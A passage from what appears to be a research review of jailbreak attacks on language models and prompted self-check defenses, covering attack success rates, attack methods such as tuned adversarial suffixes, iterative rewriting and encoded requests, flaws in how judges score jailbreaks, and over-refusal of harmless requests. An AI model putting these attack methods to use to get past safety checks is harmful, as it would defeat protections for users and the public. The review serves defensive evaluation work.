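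Reasoning effort made little difference to the attack success rate on GPT-5 mini, which was 72% at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With 50 requests per setting, the highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests. In Qwen3-14B, the signal associated with refusal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer. A separate checker could avoid this problem, but only if it did not also engage in the same harmless reasoning.

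Reasoning can also protect a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to make it comply. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. When the model wrote new reasoning with its activity altered, the figure rose to 94%. An attacker who can change the reasoning can therefore remove most of its protection.

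Another attack exploits the model's ability to judge harm. Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, try to make a model produce the answer that its own judgment would flag as unsafe. Let *p* be the chance that the model would normally give a harmful answer, and let *J* be how many times more likely it is to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one. If the model could answer as though its judgment had already flagged the result, Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a harmful answer as

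B = Jp / (Jp + 1 − p).

With *p* at 1% and *J* at 100, *B* is about 50%. Better judgment raises *J*, which Hoang and colleagues argue makes the model easier to attack. However, safety training should also lower *p*. If *p* fell to 0.01% and *J* stayed at 100, *B* would be only about 1%.

Their experiments only partly support the argument. Across 30 open models, the ASR rose with accuracy at judging harm (a correlation of 0.80), but newer and larger models also follow complicated instructions better. In a more direct test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge harm less accurately. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 71%, and the ASR fell from 81% to 24%. On three other models, accuracy dropped less and the ASR fell by less than four percentage points. On GPT-5, removing the part of the attack that casts the model as a safety judge raised the ASR from 34% to 61%, whereas the argument implies it should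 fall.

They also varied how much several models reasoned under this attack.

| Model | ASR without reasoning | ASR at the highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | about 51.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94–96% | 94–96% |

GPT-5's attack success rate was lowest, at 34%, with low reasoning effort. The 99% rate without reasoning seems to come from GPT-5 Chat, a separate version, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of reasoning. Claude wrote only about 120 tokens of reasoning at every setting, so the experiment hardly tested whether longer reasoning would help it.

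Hoang and colleagues credit the success of gpt-oss to deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to recall and apply safety rules while it reasons. The gpt-oss result is the strongest evidence for checking by reasoning, but it covers only a trained check and one kind of attack. Qwen's result shows that turning on reasoning without suitable training can make a model much easier to attack.

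### Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation

Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation (ASE) prompts an ordinary model to reason about safety. In *Trust Me, I Can Handle It* (Rashid, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model imagines three ways the request could be part of an attack, plans a defense against each, and then answers the request using this analysis. The model doesn't have to give a verdict, so ASE resembles a fused check spread over three steps.

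On 20,000 jailbreak prompts replayed from the existing JailBreakV-28k collection, ASE reduced the attack success rate from 62% to 3% on Llama 3.3 70B, from 80% to 6% on Gemma 2 27B, from 11% to 2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 6% to 1% on GPT-4o. Accuracy on MMLU rose slightly on all four models. On a summarization task, GPT-4o took 7.2 seconds per response with ASE and 2.2 seconds without it.

It is unclear how much of the protection comes from the longer reasoning. On GPT-4o, Intention Analysis, a simpler prompted defense, had an ASR of 1.0%, compared with 0.7% for ASE. ASE's larger advantage was that it usually explained its refusals. Flat refusals made up 11% of its responses, compared with 97% for Intention Analysis. The best evidence that the extra reasoning helps is that merging ASE's first two steps raised the ASR on GPT-4o to 2.9%.

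Rashid and colleagues argue that ASE can withstand attackers who know about it, because those attackers cannot remove its reasoning steps. But an attacker could influence those steps without removing them, since the model reads the user's text both when it imagines the attacks and when it answers. The researchers report no attack designed to do this and no test with repeated attempts, so ASE's low ASRs apply only to fixed jailbreaks.

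### Frontier models in 2026

Recent tests on frontier models show a wide gap in success rates between old jailbreaks and attacks that a language model writes for each request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judges from different companies rated the answer harmful.

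| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| PAP (persuasive rewriting, no feedback) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP (repeated rewriting with feedback) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The first row gives the success rate per attempt, with one attempt for each disguise. Even if all 80 successes on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the six disguises together succeeded on only about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for TAP. Feedback explains only part of that gap. On both Fable models, about half of TAP's successes came in its first round, when the attacker had little or no feedback to learn from.

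Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models but had the highest attack success rates. Franco used a different attacking model against it, which could explain some of the increase. Fable 5's rates were low partly because it often returned nothing. It answered 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, TAP succeeded 10% of the time on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12% on Fable 5.1. Franco did not test harmless requests, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 also blocked more of those.

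In a small manual sample from Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the confirmed harmful answers opened with a refusal, a caution or an educational framing before supplying the harmful material. A checker that reads the whole answer might catch some of these, but Franco tested the models without one.

A new model can look completely safe if it is tested only against old attacks. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that four earlier attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on none of 50 AdvBench requests, while a new attack succeeded on 36% or 38%, depending on the judge.

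Hidden filters make it harder to tell what reasoning contributes. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack on GPT-5 had an ASR of 14% with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and 0% with medium reasoning. But at the medium setting, the service returned an error message instead of an answer for most inputs, so the researchers suspect that a separate filter caused the 0% ASR.

Even if stronger models are harder to jailbreak, each successful jailbreak may be more dangerous. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using biology questions and found that the more capable models lost less of their ability when jailbroken. Most of the answers that Zhang and colleagues got past SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B contained little usable harmful detail, but the same success rate on a stronger model could produce much more.

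No published study seems to have run a sustained adaptive attack on a prompted self-check using a current frontier model. The closest is Thota and colleagues' test on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller commercial model, in which the attacker knew the design but could not learn from the checker's responses. Bayoumi and colleagues' ten-attempt test would be easy to repeat on a frontier model, with and without the self-check, to measure how much protection the prompt adds beyond the model's own training.

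## Studies of measurement and when a lower success rate misleads

Repeating that test on a frontier model would produce a more current number, but readers would still need to know what caused any drop in the attack success rate (ASR). A self-check can lower the ASR by stopping harmful answers. The ASR can also look low because the attack was weak, the checker reacted to something other than harm, the scoring favored the defense, or the system refused too much.

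### Attacks that barely worked

In Ding and colleagues' tests of SAGE, GCG's adversarial suffixes succeeded on only 12% of requests to Gemma and 22% of those to Qwen and to Llama when the models were undefended. SAGE reduced all three rates to 0%. With 50 requests per model, it stopped six successes on Gemma and 11 on each of the others. Plain requests had already succeeded four times on Gemma, so the suffixes added only two successes, and stopping this attack was hardly different from stopping plain requests. GPT-4o even rated the answers as slightly less harmful with the suffix (1.64 out of 5) than without it (1.78).

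The ReNeLLM results are much more informative because those prompts succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a defense and at most 2% with SAGE. Averaging over several attacks hides this difference between them, especially when researchers report the average as a "defense success rate", which also counts attacks that would have failed without the defense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six models in SAGE's 99% average, stopped 87% of the attacks with no defense.

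Replaying a suffix creates another problem because the search tunes the suffix to one exact prompt. Any text that a defense adds could disrupt it, even text unrelated to safety. Researchers could test this with a placebo, such as a block of neutral instructions of the same length. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack by removing parts of SAGE, and the attacks recovered, but they did not repeat this for GCG. Recomputing the suffix against the whole system is the stronger test. When Brown and colleagues did so, the share of requests that got past Vicuna's check rose from 0% to 59%.

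Some test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large jailbreak comparison. Undefended models had complied with 31% to 52% of them without any jailbreak. Of ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven and would not in two. Another prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a self-check refuses that request, the test counts the refusal as a successful defense, but the user would call it a false refusal.

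### Harm or odd text

Adversarial suffixes look strange, so a checker might block a request because of its suffix without recognizing that the request is harmful. As a control, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 harmless requests and gave them to each checker in three forms: plain, with the arbitrary string that the suffix search starts from, and with a suffix tuned to make Vicuna comply. The table shows the share of requests that each checker wrongly blocked when it read only the request.

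| Checker | Plain request | With starting string | With tuned suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 2% | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 68% |

In the main static test, with Vicuna as the generator, all four of these checkers blocked every harmful request that had a tuned suffix. Once a suffix was attached, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna therefore blocked both harmful and harmless requests. A filter that blocked every tuned suffix and ignored the rest of the request would have done just as well. GPT-4 passed about a third of the harmless requests, so its verdicts depended at least partly on what the user was asking.

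Vicuna seems to block odd text in general, since it blocked most requests with the starting string. Llama 3 and GPT-4 let all of those requests through, so they must have responded to something more specific in the tuned suffix, such as word fragments that look like an attempt at manipulation.

Brown and colleagues say it is unclear what a checker should do with harmless requests that carry tuned suffixes, because the same suffix could draw out a harmful answer when attached to another question. They conclude that self-evaluation does not generally harm performance. That is reasonable for a deployed system, because ordinary users don't add such suffixes to their questions.

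The control does weaken their other conclusion, that the model can still classify a request correctly when the suffix jailbreaks the generator. Blocking everything with a suffix doesn't show that the model can do this. Their results for checkers that read only the answer are better evidence, because the answer normally doesn't contain the suffix. Those checkers also stopped most attacks, letting through 0% to 15% depending on the models.

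In the control, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 69% of the harmless requests with a tuned suffix, but in the main test 85% of harmful requests with a suffix got past it and got an answer from Vicuna, compared with 95% without any check. These results are hard to reconcile, because a tool that reacts to suffixes should have blocked many more of the harmful requests. The two tests may have differed in some unreported way, so small differences between checkers in the control deserve little weight.

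The same kind of control would work for other disguises. If a self-check refuses a request for a bread recipe hidden in a code exercise, it is reacting to the exercise. An attacker who finds a less suspicious disguise might get a harmful request through.

### Counting refusal phrases

Many of the reported success rates, including Ding and colleagues', come from refusal-keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 responses, though it also reports a model judge's verdicts. It warns that the list can miss unusual refusals and can count responses that comply as refusals because they contain a listed phrase.

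A self-check can distort this count because it changes how the model refuses. SAGE's instructions supply a refusal sentence that begins with "I cannot", which is on Ding and colleagues' list. Their version of Self-Examination replaces every blocked answer with a stock apology that is also on the list. An undefended model might decline in its own words or produce something useless, and either response would count as a successful attack. Part of a measured drop in the success rate can therefore come from refusals becoming easier to recognize.

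Ding and colleagues' results for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 show how large this effect can be. The table gives the keyword ASR, with GPT-4o's average harm rating in parentheses. The last column averages over the two attacks, ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer.

| Defense | CodeAttack | DeepInception | Average of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (4.48) | 98% (4.88) | 84% (4.42) |
| Self-Reminder | 56% (1.00) | 98% (1.34) | 68% (1.64) |
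| Intention Analysis | 18% (1.08) | 18% (1.00) | 17% (1.25) |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% (1.00) | 40% (1.00) | 14% (1.05) |
| SAGE | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |

Keyword matching counted 56% of CodeAttack attempts against Self-Reminder as successful, but GPT-4o rated every response as completely harmless. SAGE did best on both measures, but its lead over Goal Prioritization was 14 percentage points by keyword matching and only 0.05 points on GPT-4o's harm scale.

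Keyword matching can also hide successful attacks. GPTFuzzer had an ASR of 52% on an undefended Gemma, so 48% of the responses contained a refusal phrase. Yet the average harm rating was 4.76 out of 5. A completely harmless response is rated 1, four points below the maximum, so at most 6% of the responses can have been completely harmless (0.24 ÷ 4). Most of the supposed refusals must therefore have contained some harmful material. This error would make a self-check look more effective than it is if the model declines first and then complies, as Qwen sometimes did under SAGE.

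On Llama-3.1-8B, keyword matching would probably make SAGE look much worse than it was. Zhang and colleagues classed 64% of the responses as neither refusals nor successful attacks, and a scorer that checked only for refusals would count many of these as successful attacks.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate each of 1,361 responses and took the median rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the 17 jailbreak methods in the reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Many jailbreaks got past the model's refusals but also made it less capable, so its answers were vague or incoherent.

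Souly and colleagues proposed a judge that gives no credit for merely avoiding a refusal:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a language model rates the other two qualities on scales from 0 to 1. This scoring reduced the average error to 0.01 and raised the rank correlation to 0.85.

Keyword matching did better in another comparison. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG's keyword rule agreed with a majority vote of three experts about 80% of the time, although it wrongly counted 23% of harmless responses as jailbreaks. The rule is adequate when most responses are plain refusals or full answers, but it is least reliable for partial answers and long safety analyses, which a self-check may produce more often. Brown and colleagues also used keyword matching to score their attacks, so both the 0% for replayed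 suffixes and the 59% for recomputed ones may include such errors.

### When judges disagree

A judge that reads the whole response avoids some of these mistakes but makes others. Zhang and colleagues used two judges to score 310,000 responses. GPT-5 mini checked whether each response carried out the harmful task, and the classifier WildGuard checked whether the response was harmful. The two judges agreed on 87.6% of the responses.

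That sounds high, but two judges who call most attacks failures will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, two judges who each label a random 10% of responses as successful attacks would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agreed 87.6% of the time, kappa would be only 0.31. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the median kappa over 31 test conditions was 0.409, which is usually considered fair to moderate.

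The disagreements changed how well some defenses seemed to work. The table shows how many of 100 requests the attacker broke within 100 attempts, according to each judge.

| Model and attack | Defense | GPT-5 mini | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, encoded request | None | 97 | 93 |
| Gemma, encoded request | SemanticSmooth | 54 | 94 |
| Gemma, character noise | None | 62 | 70 |
| Gemma, character noise | SemanticSmooth | 41 | 99 |
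| Gemma, encoded request | SAGE | 15 | 25 |
| Qwen, encoded request | SAGE | 22 | 12 |

SemanticSmooth protected 43 more requests from the encoded attack according to GPT-5 mini, but none according to WildGuard. The two judges differed by 40 requests in that condition and by 58 with character noise. SemanticSmooth's paraphrasing tended to make the responses restate the request, and WildGuard flagged the harmful intent in that restatement even when the answer gave no help.

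SAGE's figures changed less, but whether it protected Gemma or Qwen better depends on the judge. The main finding, that repeated encoded requests often defeated SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, holds under both judges (67 requests by one count and 72 by the other).

Zhang and colleagues prefer GPT-5 mini to WildGuard because they want to measure whether the attacker got what they wanted, and WildGuard was not given that task. They have limited evidence that GPT-5 mini does this well. Its labels agreed with one author's on 100 responses with a kappa of 0.68, but those responses came from an earlier project. Only two involved SAGE, and none came from repeated attempts or from the four models in the study. Zhang and colleagues also warn that HarmBench's scoring code records "safe" when a call to the judge fails, so a service outage can look like a successful defense.

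Chouldechova and colleagues explain how a judge's errors affect comparisons. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected ASR is

tα + f(1 − α).

In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. This also happens in practice. Two judges used in an earlier study often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models.

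A self-check can cause the same problem by changing the answers. Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% with and without the check, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers. If the check makes the model open harmful answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches might fall from 90% to 50%. The measured ASR would then fall from 47.5% to 27.5% without any gain in safety.

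Some judges are easily misled in this way. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers that three small models, prompted to act as judges, had correctly flagged. The models then reversed 39%, 83% and 88% of their verdicts, though the last two figures are based on only 47 and 16 answers. HarmBench's trained classifier reversed 0.4%. Gao had not tuned the prompts, and Zhou and colleagues found much lower rates with stronger judges, so the high figures don't apply to prompted judges in general. The trained classifier was also vulnerable to deliberate attack, as a gradient search reversed 21 of 30 verdicts.

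Gao recommends correcting the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. The corrected ASR can still be far too high when a defense has made harmful answers rare. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier wrongly flags about 16% of harmless answers. If the true ASR were 1% and that error rate stayed the same, the classifier would report about 17%, and multiplying by its measured precision of 0.835 would only lower this to 14%. The real error would probably be smaller, because most blocked requests get a stock refusal that is easy to classify. Even so, researchers need to measure the judge's errors on answers from the defended system.

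Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how reliable judges are. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, was right 92.3% of the time. The StrongREJECT judge was right 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that four judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance at classifying a balanced selection of difficult answers. They drew the selection from answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, for which they had collected 6,642 human labels. People agreed that the answer was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22%.

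The results are compatible if judges are reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones. In Mu's second set, which left out refusals, the JailbreakBench judge's precision fell to 64.7%, though JADES still did well. Borderline answers may matter more after a self-check, because the check should remove the most obviously harmful drafts first. Schwinn and colleagues did not test how defenses affect judges.

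Judge errors can also make a defense look worse than it is, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. This may have happened in Bayoumi and colleagues' test. When Schwinn and colleagues compared attacks, best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate on one small model, but the lowest after they corrected for judge precision. They suggest collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack worked.

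### Attempts that repeat each other

A test can record 100 attempts when the attacker has effectively made only one. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their early experiments. Their encoded attack sent the same prompt each time to a model with temperature zero and a fixed random seed, so it produced 100 near copies. The responses differed only because of small numerical variations in how the server processed requests together. Reading them individually would not have revealed the problem, because each looked normal.

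Near copies make a defense look stronger against repeated attack than it is. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 and ran the whole experiment again. They now recommend a simple check for any best-of-N result:

diversity = median number of distinct responses per request / number of attempts

A value near 1 suggests that the attempts differed. After the correction, the main conditions scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value can occur even when nothing is wrong, because a defense that keeps blocking a request may return the same refusal every time. When the value is low, researchers need to check whether the prompts varied and whether the model had any randomness.

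Researchers must also match the number of attempts when they compare success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an ASR of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had up to 392 responses per request to choose from, while GCG had one, so the two rates are not comparable. A self-check would similarly look more effective than it is if researchers gave the attacker many attempts against the undefended model and only one against the defended system.

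### False refusals and lost usefulness

A low attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the system still answers harmless requests. Ding and colleagues measured this indirectly with exams and open-ended questions. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GPT-4o rated the open-ended answers from 1 to 5.

| Defense | Average ASR, seven attacks | MMLU | GSM8K | Open-ended answers |
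|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 72% | 93% | 4.58 |
| Self-Reminder | 43% | 75% | 93% | 4.54 |
| Self-Examination | 29% | 66% | 93% | 4.53 |
| Intention Analysis | 41% | 69% | 88% | 4.04 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5% | 61% | 88% | 3.92 |
| SAGE | 1% | 71% | 93% | 4.39 |

Goal Prioritization and SAGE differ by only four percentage points in attack success rate, but Goal Prioritization lost 11 points on MMLU and SAGE lost one. SAGE's open-ended answers were somewhat worse, though. On Gemma, they were rated less engaging, with the score falling from 4.79 to 3.90.

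Self-Examination lowered benchmark scores by widely varying amounts across models. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score fell from 88% to 77%, and GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score fell from 77% to 61%. If false refusals caused the whole loss and were equally likely on questions the model would get right and wrong, the check blocked about one in eight GSM8K problems and one in five MMLU questions. Brown and colleagues' checkers blocked far fewer plain harmless requests, between 0% and 2%. The two checks used different prompts and read different texts, so a low false-refusal rate for one self-check is weak evidence that another's will be low.

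Neither test used many questions near the boundary of what a system should refuse. A pharmacist asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about malware is more likely to be wrongly refused than someone asking a math question. Thota and colleagues did test sensitive but harmless requests, and their three-part Gemini check blocked 6% of them.

If attacks are rare, wrongly blocking even a small share of harmless requests can affect many people. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its self-check wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It would turn away about 2,000 legitimate requests to stop at most 100 harmful ones. That might be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but the attack success rate alone isn't enough to decide whether it is.

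Making the model less capable can also lower the ASR directly. If a defense makes every answer shorter and vaguer, a judge that checks for specific harmful detail will find less of it. Researchers can test for this by giving the defended model harmless tasks that need a similar level of detail.

### A test for any reported drop

Readers can ask four questions about any claim that a self-check reduced the ASR:

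1. Did the researchers recompute the attack with the full defense in place?
2. How many tries did the attacker get per request, and did the tries really differ?
3. Who scored the answers, and did anyone compare those scores with human judgments of answers from the defended system?
4. What happened to harmless requests, including sensitive ones and ones in the same disguise as the attack?

The table applies them to Ding and colleagues' headline result, Brown and colleagues' static test of a Vicuna checker, and Zhang and colleagues' attack on SAGE with Llama-3.1-8B.

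| Reported result | Recomputed? | Tries | Scoring | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE stops 99% of attacks | None reported | One, at temperature zero | Refusal phrases, plus GPT-4o ratings | Small losses on exams and open-ended questions |
| Vicuna's check cuts ASR from 95% to 0% | No; 59% got through after recomputing | One suffix shared by all requests | Refusal phrases | 2% of plain requests blocked, but 100% with a tuned suffix |
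| SAGE cuts requests broken from 95 to 67 | No; an existing encoding, repeated | 100 distinct responses or nearly so | GPT-5 mini, with little human checking of SAGE answers | Not measured |

The first two results show that the defenses can stop particular prompts, but are poor estimates of how well they protect against an attacker who adapts. The third gives the attacker many more chances, so the 28 requests for which SAGE still prevented a jailbreak are better evidence that it is a real obstacle. An attack revised against SAGE might succeed on some of those as well.
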